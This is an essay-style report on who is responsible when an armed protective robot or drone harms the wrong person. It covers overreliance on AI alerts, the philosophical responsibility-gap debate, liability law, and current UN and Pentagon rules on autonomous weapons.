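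Uncertainty is hard to show clearly. According to the students' complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the Kenwood alert carried a 90% confidence rating. A reviewer could easily take this to mean that the object was a gun nine times out of ten, although fewer than 1 alert in 100 had required police. A better display would show the guard how many similar alerts were real.

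General warnings about a machine's reliability have little effect. The robot in the drone experiments said it could make mistakes, and most people followed it anyway. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, respondents switched only about two percentage points more often when the AI was described as extensively tested than when it was described as still in testing. Information about the particular case seems more useful. In a flight simulator, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave some pilots a continuously updated estimate of how far to trust an aid that detected ice on the aircraft, and those pilots stalled less often. However, a guard who knows that a robot is unsure still has to notice what it missed. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that displaying an AI's confidence helped people judge when to trust it but didn't make their joint decisions more accurate.

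Another idea is to make the guard commit to an answer before he sees the robot's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that this and similar measures reduced overreliance on AI compared with showing people an explanation, although people liked them less. It isn't a complete remedy, since the participants in the drone experiments had also committed to an answer first. It also takes time, so it suits only cases where a delay does no harm.

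Planted test alarms may help most, because they can both train the guard and measure his performance. Airports already do this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Wolfe and his colleagues found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. US airports were using planted images in 2015, when undercover investigators reportedly got banned items through checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. But those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including searches of people, so they don't show that the images failed.

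For a robot with gel, the planted alarms should include staged attacks, to test whether the guard approves force when he should, and harmless scenes with a false label, to test whether he refuses. The spray has to be disconnected during these tests. The guard might mistake a real attack for a test, so he should have to respond to every alarm as if it were real and learn only afterwards which it was. The owner should decide beforehand how many times the guard may approve force on a false alarm before the owner removes the robot's gel, since the owner will be tempted to forgive a guard who is otherwise reliable.

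## Who is responsible when a robot harms the wrong person?

Testing and training won't prevent every mistake. Suppose a man with a knife grabs a woman's sleeve in the car park, and her friend takes her other arm and pulls her away. The robot's software labels the friend as the attacker. The guard has two seconds to veto the spray and doesn't. The gel hits the friend in the eyes, and he falls against a kerb, breaks his wrist and can't work for two months. He wants to know whose fault it was, and he wants somebody to pay his bills.

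Suppose also that the maker had staged 40 rescues with actors. In 6 of them, the software mistook the rescuer for the attacker, which the maker mentioned deep in the manual. The building's owner had switched the robot from waiting for approval to acting after a two-second countdown, to save on guards. The security company operating the robot had given one guard 30 robots to watch. A city official had licensed the robot after reading the maker's summary.

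| Party | What they could foresee | What they could control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maker | The software sometimes mistakes rescuers for attackers | Design, tests, warnings and updates |
| Owner | A shorter check lets more mistakes through | Whether the robot has gel and waits for approval |
| Operator (the security company) | One guard can't follow 30 robots | Staffing, training and maintenance |
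| Supervisor (the guard) | Nothing about this incident until the alert | A stop button, for two seconds |
| Authorising official | Whatever the full test results showed | Whether to license the robot, and on what conditions |

None of them could have foreseen that the robot would spray this particular man that night. Some philosophers think this would leave nobody responsible if the machine were autonomous enough.

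### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine does harm and no person seems fairly to blame. The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). Matthias argues that the operator is normally responsible when a machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. The operator has control because she knows from the manual what to expect. A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this arrangement. In one of his examples, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power, and it runs into a child. The manufacturer didn't program the gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it. The manufacturer also can't remove all such errors beforehand, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.

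Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turns this into an argument against autonomous weapons. He imagines a drone that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned the army that this might happen, or if the drone had learned to behave in ways they couldn't predict. It would also be unfair to blame the commander if the drone really chose its own targets. Blaming the drone makes sense only if people can punish it, which requires that it can suffer. But if it can suffer, sending it to war in place of a soldier still puts something that can suffer at risk.

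Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough knowledge and control.
2. When a robot learns or chooses its own targets, nobody has enough knowledge and control of whom it harms.
3. The robot can't be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible.
5. It is wrong to use force by means that typically leave nobody responsible for wrongful harm.
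6. So it is wrong to let such robots use force.

Matthias defends only the first four steps. He thinks society can't realistically give up learning machines, so it has to find a new way to deal with the gap. Sparrow adds the last two steps for deaths in war. He thinks we owe it even to an enemy that somebody can be held responsible for killing him, and that the enemy's relatives are entitled to know who that person is and what their reasons were. The friend in the car park survived, but he can reasonably ask for the same.

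The second step is weak for a patrol robot. Matthias's best examples keep learning while in use, but a maker can freeze a patrol robot's software before release and test that version, and it should do so if the robot carries gel. Frozen software can still surprise people, but this maker's tests had already revealed the mistake that injured the friend. Matthias is also wrong about this case if he thinks we can't do without the machine. One of his examples is a cancer detector for villages with no pathologist, where the alternative may be no diagnosis, but the car park's owner could keep the robot and leave out the gel.

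Sparrow accepts that requiring a human to approve lethal force would avoid the problem for now. He expects armies to drop the requirement as combat gets faster. He also points out that human approval doesn't help much if the human relies on another machine to interpret the scene. A fighter pilot may see only icons that software has marked as hostile. A guard who sees the word "attacker" above the friend's head is in a similar position.

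### Answering for a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts that responsibility requires control but denies that commanders lack it. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order she can give such that:

- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
- if she didn't give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

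By this test, the owner didn't control whether the robot sprayed the friend. If he switched it on in a hundred similar situations, it might spray the right man in many of them and nobody in others. But he did control whether people in the car park were exposed to a robot that might spray them by mistake. Himmelreich calls this kind of outcome probabilistic and compares it to a case in which a killer starts a machine that randomly kills one of two captives. The killer doesn't control which captive dies, but that doesn't excuse him.

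Unlike the killer, the owner meant to protect people, so Himmelreich's other example is closer to the owner's case. A mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is dangerous, and both the climber and a ranger die. Even if she did nothing wrong, she is answerable for the decision, which means she has to explain why she took the risk and perhaps apologise.

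This reply works for the car park's owner, who chose to expose people to an armed robot and can be asked to justify that choice. It doesn't show that he is to blame for the broken wrist. Himmelreich also sets aside the question of what the commander knew. If the maker had hidden its test results, the owner would have controlled a risk he couldn't estimate, and the maker would bear much more responsibility.

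Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reach a similar conclusion using one of Sparrow's own comparisons. Sparrow likens autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to be blamed for them. Simpson and Müller reply that the adults who arm the children are plainly responsible for what happens. Likewise, someone who gives a learner the car keys and lets her drive alone is negligent, even though the learner is steering. They do accept that a machine built to a proper standard can sometimes cause harm for which nobody is to blame, and in that case they think the important question is whether it was fair to impose the risk.

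Several people can also share responsibility. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, divides it among a weapon's creators and its military and civilian superiors. Kiener (2025) argues that AI creates an abundance of responsible people, not a gap. This describes the car park case better. The maker played down a known fault, the owner shortened the check to save money, and the operator gave the guard an impossible workload. If the official never asked for the full test results, he shares the blame too. It is harder to get an answer from them because each can point to the others, but that doesn't make any of them innocent.

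There would be a real gap in responsibility only if everyone had been careful. Suppose the maker had tested and disclosed everything, the guard had plenty of time, and the robot still sprayed the friend because of a trick of the light that no one could have anticipated. For such cases, Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility for the robot's actions in advance. If the owner signed such a promise, the friend would have somebody to go to and the owner would have a reason to be careful. But signing a form can't make someone guilty, so the promise is much better for deciding who pays than for deciding who did wrong.

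### Does the gap exist, and would it matter?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can extend to new kinds of machine, so he rejects both the conclusion that nobody is responsible and the assumption that machines fall wholly outside the practice. People who blame someone often demand an explanation and try to change that person's behavior. They can do something similar with a robot by inspecting and correcting its software.

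Correcting the robot may well protect the next rescuer. It does much less for the friend, because a retrained robot has not admitted fault or made up for the injury. Tigard's conclusion is right in the original car park case, but for the simpler reason that several people there behaved badly. If everyone had been careful, his view would imply that the robot should be corrected but that nobody owes the friend an apology.

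Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but denies that they are always bad. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he considers choices in which a person must do something regrettable whatever they decide. People sometimes hand such choices to somebody else, who then bears the psychological burden. Danaher argues that delegating them to a machine can be less burdensome, provided we accept some responsibility gaps.

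A protective robot could face a tragic choice of this kind if two people were under attack at opposite ends of the car park and it could reach only one. A guard who had to choose might feel guilty for years, so it could be kinder to let the robot follow a rule. But the robot that sprayed the friend didn't face a tragic choice. It should have sprayed the man with the knife or nobody, and Danaher's argument gives the friend no reason to accept the software's mistake.

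Danaher distinguishes several kinds of responsibility gap, according to a review in Jotwell, including one in which nobody can give a public account of the harm. Even in the tragic case, where it may be fine to spare a guard from blame, the owner should still have to explain why the robot goes to the nearer victim.

### The moral crumple zone

People can also blame the wrong person, as the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

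One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve. The operators then made the accident worse, and much of the blame fell on them. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Its speed sensors iced over, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious errors, but they had little practice flying by hand at that altitude because the automation normally did it.

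Responsibility was less clear-cut when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also found that Uber's software didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, that the company supervised its drivers poorly, and that it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. An attentive driver could probably have prevented the death, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat. But Uber had given her alone a monotonous job that people are known to do badly, and the state prosecuted no one else.

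The guard in the car park has a much better excuse. In the earlier timing example, a guard needed 5.5 seconds to receive an alert, understand it and decide. If this guard is no faster, the two-second veto window was too short for him to save the friend. Being asleep would have made no difference, so if he was, his employer can discipline him for sleeping but shouldn't blame him for the broken wrist.

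Accident investigators sometimes use a "substitution test", which asks whether another competent person in the same position would probably have done the same. The owner could show the same alert, with the same countdown, to ten trained guards. If nine of them failed to stop the spray, the fault would lie with whoever chose that countdown.

Blaming the guard could also make the robot less useful. If he will lose his job over a mistaken spray but faces no penalty for an attack he failed to stop, his safest choice is to veto everything. His employer should hold him accountable for both mistakes, but only when he had time to avoid them.

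A contract that makes the guard "responsible for all uses of force" would create a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system they barely control. Nobody should accept that responsibility without the time, information and authority to refuse the use of force. If the guard has only two seconds to decide, the owner shouldn't be able to count that as human oversight when buying the robot and then blame the guard when it hurts someone.

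### Blame and compensation

A friend injured by the robot has bills to pay whether or not anybody behaved badly. Blame depends on what a person knew, could do and cared about, so there may be nobody to blame, but the friend can still be compensated as long as there is a rule about who pays.

New Zealand has largely separated compensation from fault. Since 1974, a public scheme has paid for treatment and part of the lost earnings of people injured in accidents, regardless of who was at fault. In return, they usually can't sue for compensation. A similar fund for protective robots could pay the person harmed within weeks, even if everyone had been careful.

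Compensation can become a substitute for preventing harm and investigating it. If a common fund pays for every mistake, an owner who spends too little on safeguards shifts the cost onto owners who spend enough. The fund should therefore charge more to owners whose robots hurt people, and the search for what went wrong should continue after the injured person is paid.

### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

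Most countries have no such scheme for robots, so the friend would have to rely on ordinary liability law. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that lawyers have long dealt with people who act through others, and that the doctrines they use could fill many of the supposed gaps in responsibility. The rules vary by country and, in the United States, by state.

A negligence claim requires the friend to show that someone owed him a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby injured him. In *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A person is negligent if they omit a precaution for which

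B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that a second camera would cost $4,000 a year and prevent two mistaken sprays, each causing $10,000 of harm. The owner would be spending $4,000 to prevent $20,000 of harm, so leaving out the camera looks negligent. The sum is harder for the countdown. Waiting for approval would prevent some mistaken sprays, but its burden includes wages and also the attacks that the robot would no longer stop in time.

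If the friend sues in negligence, he has to prove what went wrong inside a machine he has never seen, and he gets nothing if everybody took reasonable care. Someone harmed by a human defender's reasonable mistake can also get nothing. In *Ashley v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2008), where police had shot dead an unarmed man during a raid, the House of Lords held that a defendant who relies on a mistaken belief in self-defence must have held it on reasonable grounds. A robot has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, so a court would probably ask whether the people behind it had good reason to trust its labels. The spring-gun cases showed that the owner also can't escape liability by saying that a machine did it.

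Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm even if they were careful. Courts in many places apply it to people who keep wild animals or use explosives, because they create an unusual danger for their own purposes. The same reasoning fits an owner who puts an armed robot among strangers. The owner decides how many robots to use and how readily they spray, while someone sprayed by mistake can do almost nothing to protect themselves. It is unsettled whether courts would extend the rule to robots.

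The best objection to strict liability is that it might lead owners to install too few useful robots. An owner would have to pay for every mistake his robot makes, but a woman it saves from a stabbing doesn't pay him what her life is worth to her. This objection is a reason to subsidise robots that demonstrably protect people, which spreads the cost more fairly than leaving it with the people they injure.

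Under product liability law in the United States, the friend could argue against the maker that the robot departed from its intended design, that the design was unreasonably dangerous, or that the warnings were inadequate. The maker's tests would support the last two arguments. But for a design claim, many courts would want him to show that a safer design was feasible, such as one that sounds a siren when two people are pulling at the same woman.

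The European Union has revised its rules in Directive 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to put it into national law, and products already on the market stay under the old rules from 1985. Several changes would help the friend:

- Software counts as a product, and makers can be liable for defects that come from updates, or from a lack of security updates, under their control.
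- In deciding whether a product is defective, courts consider the effects of its ability to keep learning. If its purpose is to prevent damage, they also consider any failure to do so.
- Once the friend has made a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or its causal link to the injury once he has shown that it is likely. The maker can try to rebut this.

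Somebody else's contribution to the injury also doesn't reduce what the maker owes the friend. If the guard failed to press the button, for example, the maker can't pay the friend only half for that reason, though it may try to recover money from the security company afterwards. This stops the maker from limiting its liability to an injured person by blaming the guard.

The directive still has limits. The friend must show that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and one mistake doesn't always prove that. In most member states, the maker can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The directive generally doesn't apply to an owner who merely uses the robot badly, unless he modifies it so substantially that he counts as its manufacturer.

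In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to sue such an owner. In some cases, a court could have presumed that the owner's breach of a duty of care caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims against owners and operators.

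### When the pilot works for a private company

Product liability doesn't help much if the machine works correctly but its pilot picks the wrong person. For example, a pilot of the Deltona school drones, who works for a private company in Texas, could ram a drone into a student who is dragging a wounded classmate out of a corridor.

The student could sue the pilot for negligence or battery. The pilot could reply that he was defending others, but he would generally need reasonable grounds for thinking the student was the attacker. A claim against the company would be more useful to the student, since employers are normally liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. The company might try to avoid liability by calling its pilots independent contractors, but courts look at how much control it has over the work as well as at the label. This company trains a whole team,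 gives it a tactical commander and supplies the drones, which looks a lot like employment. The student could also sue the company for its own failings, such as out-of-date maps or too few pilots.

Suing the school district would be harder, because Florida usually caps the damages people can recover from public bodies. A police officer who approved the ramming might also be partly responsible, depending on what the pilot had told them. If the officer approved it because the pilot in Texas said "we have the shooter", the officer could end up in much the same position as the guard with his red label.

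It is less clear whether the pilot could claim qualified immunity, which shields police officers and other US officials from many federal civil rights claims unless they violated a clearly established right. In *Richardson v McKnight* (1997), the Supreme Court denied this immunity to guards employed by a private prison company. In *Filarsky v Delia* (2012), the Court allowed a private lawyer to claim it after a city hired him for an investigation. A drone pilot who works for a company but acts alongside police has something in common with both. Before a school installs the drones, it should agree with the company and its insurer on who will pay if a student is injured, so that the student doesn't have to wait years for the courts to decide.

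### Making responsibility traceable

The tracing condition described earlier requires somebody who understands the robot and accepts responsibility for its use. In practice, a written record should name one person responsible for the software release, one for the settings, one for staffing and one for the decision to allow force at that site before the robot starts work. Each person needs the power to stop what they are signing for. When one of them leaves the job, the robot's gel should stay locked until a successor has signed.

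A log is then needed to connect these people to what happened. The choice of what to record can decide who takes the blame. Suppose that the log of the friend's injury looks like this:

| Seconds | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0.0 | Software labels the friend as the attacker |
| 0.1 | Robot sends the alert and starts the two-second countdown |
| 1.3 | Picture appears on the guard's screen |
| 2.1 | Countdown ends and the robot sprays |
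| 2.6 | Guard presses "stop" |

The log shows that the guard saw the picture for only 0.8 seconds before the robot sprayed, and that he pressed "stop" 1.3 seconds after it appeared. A log that recorded only "no veto received" would have made him look careless. The actual log also implicates whoever started the countdown without first checking that the picture had arrived. At Kenwood High School, the recorded times likewise showed that reviewers had cancelled the alert well before police reached the teenagers.

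The people a log might incriminate shouldn't be the only ones who hold it. The robot should send a copy to an independent custodian as events happen, with some protection against later editing, and its clock should match the one on the guard's screen. The friend's lawyer should be able to see the relevant part without publishing video of everyone else who parked there that night. If the owner loses the log without a good explanation, courts should presume that it would have supported the friend, because otherwise owners would have a reason to lose it.

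Insurance would ensure there is money to pay him. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 offers a useful model. When an insured car that is driving itself causes an accident, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. In the car park case, this approach would spare the friend a long argument between the maker, the owner and the security company. However, liability policies commonly exclude injuries that the insured person intended, often with an exception for reasonable force in defence of people. Because the use of the spray is deliberate even when the robot targets the wrong person, the policy should explicitly cover mistaken force.

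The owner should also have to investigate every use of force, even those that seem to have gone well, and somebody outside the companies involved should investigate every injury. Aviation shows how to keep learning separate from blaming. The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes its view of what caused an accident, but the parties to a lawsuit for damages can't use its reports as evidence, only the underlying facts. This makes it safer for people to be candid. In the robot's case, an investigator could publish the cause while the friend's lawyer relied on the log. The friend should get the findings in plain language, including the name of the person who chose the two-second countdown and the reason they gave.

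## What do existing laws and rules require?

Liability law mostly matters after a robot has hurt someone. Few rules govern beforehand whether, for example, the owner of a car park may arm a robot, and lawmakers wrote most of those rules with police officers, soldiers or factory machines in mind.

### Human rights law and force outside war

The main international standard on police use of force is the UN's Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, which a UN crime congress adopted in 1990. Under the Principles, officers should try non-violent means first. They may fire at a person only to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or in a few similarly grave situations, and only if less extreme means are insufficient. They should warn the person and leave time to obey, unless that would endanger somebody or be pointless. Afterwards they have to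 get medical help for anyone injured and report what they did.

The UN human rights office added guidance on less-lethal weapons in 2020. Under this guidance, police should use hand-held irritant sprays only when they have reason to believe somebody is about to be injured, so they may not spray a protester who merely refuses to move. The guidance also calls on states to review and test such weapons before police receive them. A canister that passed tests for hand-held use would need new tests on a robot, because the robot changes the range, the aim and what the user can see.

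*Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017), a briefing for the Geneva Academy, a centre for international law, concludes that human rights law leaves "extremely limited" scope for autonomous weapons. The laws of war often allow soldiers to attack people by category, for instance because they are enemy fighters, but human rights law normally requires a reason that concerns the individual, such as that this man is about to stab this woman. According to Brehm, people must be "continuously and actively (personally) engaged" in every use of force outside combat, and they must be able to explain the reasoning behind the software's decision in the particular case.

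A guard who drives the robot himself could meet that standard, but a robot that sprays after a two-second countdown could not, nor could the robot in the glass refuge, which nobody watches.

Christof Heyns objected to such weapons on grounds of dignity. According to Brehm, he also argued as a UN investigator that applying the law involves value judgements that depend on context, which programmers can't easily turn into algorithms. In a 2016 report on the policing of protests, Heyns and another UN investigator called for a ban on weapons that need no meaningful human control. They added that police should use remotely controlled force only with the greatest caution, a warning that also applies to the Deltona drones.

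These are arguments about what existing law implies, and courts have had little chance to test them. When Brehm wrote, no rule of international law specifically restricted autonomy in weapons. The nearest case is *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v Germany* (2001), which concerned the border between East and West Germany, where East Germany had installed mines and guns that fired automatically at people trying to leave. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the convictions of former East German leaders for deaths at the border, and it criticised the automatic and indiscriminate effect of the devices. The judgment doesn't settle the car park case, because those guns killed people who were threatening nobody. If a robot's software could assess what a particular man was doing, the objection to targeting by category would be much weaker. Brehm would still want a person to take part in the decision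 and be able to explain it.

Human rights treaties bind states, so someone sprayed by a robot usually can't sue its owner under one. But states must also protect people from each other. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that a government that authorises private parties to use potentially lethal force must ensure that they respect the right to life. A government that lets landlords arm their robots therefore has a duty to regulate them.

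The owner himself must comply with national law on assault, self-defence and weapons, which varies widely. In Britain, the Firearms Act 1968 treats pepper spray as a prohibited weapon, so the robot would be unlawful without special permission, however closely a guard supervised it. Most US states let people carry pepper spray for self-defence, within limits that vary. California requires private security guards to take a course before they carry it at work. Such a course teaches guards to judge when to spray and to aim properly, but it doesn't ensure that a robot can do either.

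### Dallas, San Francisco and the police

In July 2016, Dallas police used a robot to kill Micah Johnson, a gunman who had shot police officers and retreated into a college building. After hours of negotiations failed, police put about a pound of C-4 explosive on the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove the robot close to him and set off the explosive. The police chief, David Brown, said every other option would have exposed his officers to grave danger. A grand jury declined to charge any of them.

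Officers steered the robot and decided to kill Johnson, and no special rule on robots applied. The US Constitution required the force to be reasonable, just as if an officer had shot him. According to the Policing Project, American police have not killed anyone with a robot since, though little prevents a department from arming one.

A 2021 California law requires police to get their local elected body's approval for a public policy on their military equipment, which includes remote-controlled ground vehicles. Under that law, San Francisco's police asked the city's Board of Supervisors in November 2022 for permission to send in a robot with explosives in an extreme case. They had about a dozen working robots, none of them armed. The board voted 8 to 3 to allow it when lives were in imminent danger and other options would not work, and left the decision to a few senior officers. Protests followed,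 and a week later the board banned lethal use for the time being and sent the matter back to a committee.

The state law worked in that it made elected officials take a public position before anyone was killed, which didn't happen in Dallas. But the board was deciding only what the police could do, and neither version of the policy addressed private patrol robots, such as one used by an office landlord in San Francisco.

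### Armed drones and the school pilots

Drones have attracted more legislation than wheeled robots. In 2015 North Dakota barred its police from arming drones with lethal weapons. The original bill would have barred all weapons, but legislators narrowed it, so the law does not prohibit Tasers or pepper spray. Laws against weaponised drones in Nevada, Oregon and Wisconsin also apply to private operators, though their definitions and exceptions vary.

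A 2018 federal law prohibits flying a drone that carries a dangerous weapon without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration. A weapon is dangerous if it can readily cause death or serious injury. Pepper gel may not meet this definition, but a drone that rams people arguably might. The agency regulates outdoor airspace, so the law doesn't apply to drones that stay inside a school. Florida also has a statute against drones with attached weapons. Whether the Deltona drones comply may depend on whether a gel launcher counts as a weapon and on any exemption the legislature has granted.

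Grants fund the school pilots. Georgia's legislature approved about $550,000, roughly as much as Florida's did, and Louisiana's was close to passing a similar measure in May 2026, Blad reports. Federal school safety grants generally don't pay for drones, but in May the House Appropriations Committee said in a report that the Justice Department should let schools spend some of this money on "American-made, non-lethal drone systems".

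The word "non-lethal" in that sentence needs a definition, since the pilots may ram people. The condition won't exclude anything unless Congress or the department sets a limit, for example on the energy of an impact to the head. The grants also don't settle the more important question of who may order an armed drone to attack. At Deltona, the company's account of who gives that order changed within a year from a sworn officer to its own staff, apparently without anybody amending a law.

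### The Pentagon's directive

The military has much more detailed rules. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also covers non-lethal force, so it would apply to a gel-spraying robot at an army base but not to an unarmed robot.

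The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets out how it may approve weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. For certain kinds, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a new weapon before formal development, and senior officials must approve it again before troops receive it. As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through this review. People often misreport these requirements. The text doesn't support a defence official's 2026 claim, reported in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive. Nor does it ban the kinds of weapons that need senior review, though Lawfare describes this misunderstanding as common even inside the Pentagon.

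Several kinds of weapon can skip it. The table shows how the exemptions would apply to some military protective systems.

| System | Senior review needed? |
| --- | --- |
| Robot that sprays only people whom an operator has selected | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
| Robot that selects a person and sprays unless a supervisor stops it | Yes |
| Supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking a staffed base | No |
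| Autonomous jammer that disables drones without physical force | No |

As in the 2012 version, supervised weapons face lighter requirements when they defend people against sudden or massed attacks, but only if they target objects. This limit is sensible because missiles are much easier to recognise than human attackers.

Under the condition in the first row, a robot that also has a mode in which it picks its own targets needs the full review, even if operators normally leave that mode off. The car park's owner faces no such review if he switches his robot from requiring approval to using a countdown.

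Two other requirements for autonomous weapons would work well for civilian robots. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its operator intended, it must stop or get further human input. If its software, surroundings or intended targets change substantially after approval, it needs a new review. The owner of a robot that guards a car park should have to get a similar review if a nightclub opens next door.

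These rules may already have changed. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon in a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The 90 days ended on 3 September. A June copy of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives January 2023 as the date of the latest version, but that copy predates the deadline, so it is worth checking for a newer version before relying on the 2023 text.

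Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum, which aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He feared that a hurried update would cut back testing or human judgement, and asked, among other things, how the Pentagon would stop adversaries from tricking its weapons into shooting at friendly troops or civilians. Around the same time, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the human-judgement requirement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress passed the bill, a defence secretary could no longer drop the requirement by rewriting a directive.

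Other Pentagon documents point towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a report by Bloomberg journalists who reviewed a targeting doctrine that the military revised in April 2026. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, but it envisages future systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor. It also raises the possibility of adopting completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

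In September the defence secretary also told the services to approve anti-drone equipment faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish weapon reviews within 10 days of getting the information they need, and that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. The memo doesn't change the rules on when troops may fire. Delay can lead to deaths when drones are attacking a base. Reusing old test results is reasonable for a net that catches the same drone at two similar bases, but much less so for a gel robot moving from an office car park to a hospital, where many more people stumble, shout or hold on to each other.

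### The UN weapons talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

An expert group of government delegates met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft the elements of a possible agreement, and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair summarised the text at a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The draft text describes the weapons concerned, requires human control and judgement so that their use complies with the law of armed conflict, and explains some of how people exercise that control. It also calls for ways to reduce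 risks over a weapon's whole life, and for people to be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft from December, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Late in the talks, delegates changed this to "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, the Greek delegate preferred the earlier version but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

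Delegates didn't agree on what the phrase "control and human judgment" commits them to. Turkey said, in another United Nations transcript, that the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia's delegate called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form. Austria's delegate said that humans must always remain in control and warned against differing national interpretations. All of them could still support the text. If the guard who oversees 30 robots and has three seconds per alert worked for an army, one government could probably claim that he provides the control and judgment described, and another could deny it.

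The group also dropped a paragraph. The chair explained that some delegations refused to accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties, according to a transcript from the final week, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Austria's delegate later complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

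The parties then met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV (2026). The Turkish broadcaster Anews reports that the expert group will continue through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend a legal form for the result. The result could be a binding protocol or something weaker.

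Most governments wanted more than this. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, and said that more than 95 supported a treaty during the conference. In October, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations. Campaigners blamed the outcome mainly on Russia, but also on the United States. Russia's delegate had said in September that there was no convincing argument for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war.

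A majority in the General Assembly could also start negotiations without waiting for consensus. The resulting treaty would not bind states that stayed out, which might include the countries building most of the weapons. Campaigners might still accept that, because a treaty can make a weapon disreputable even among governments that never sign.

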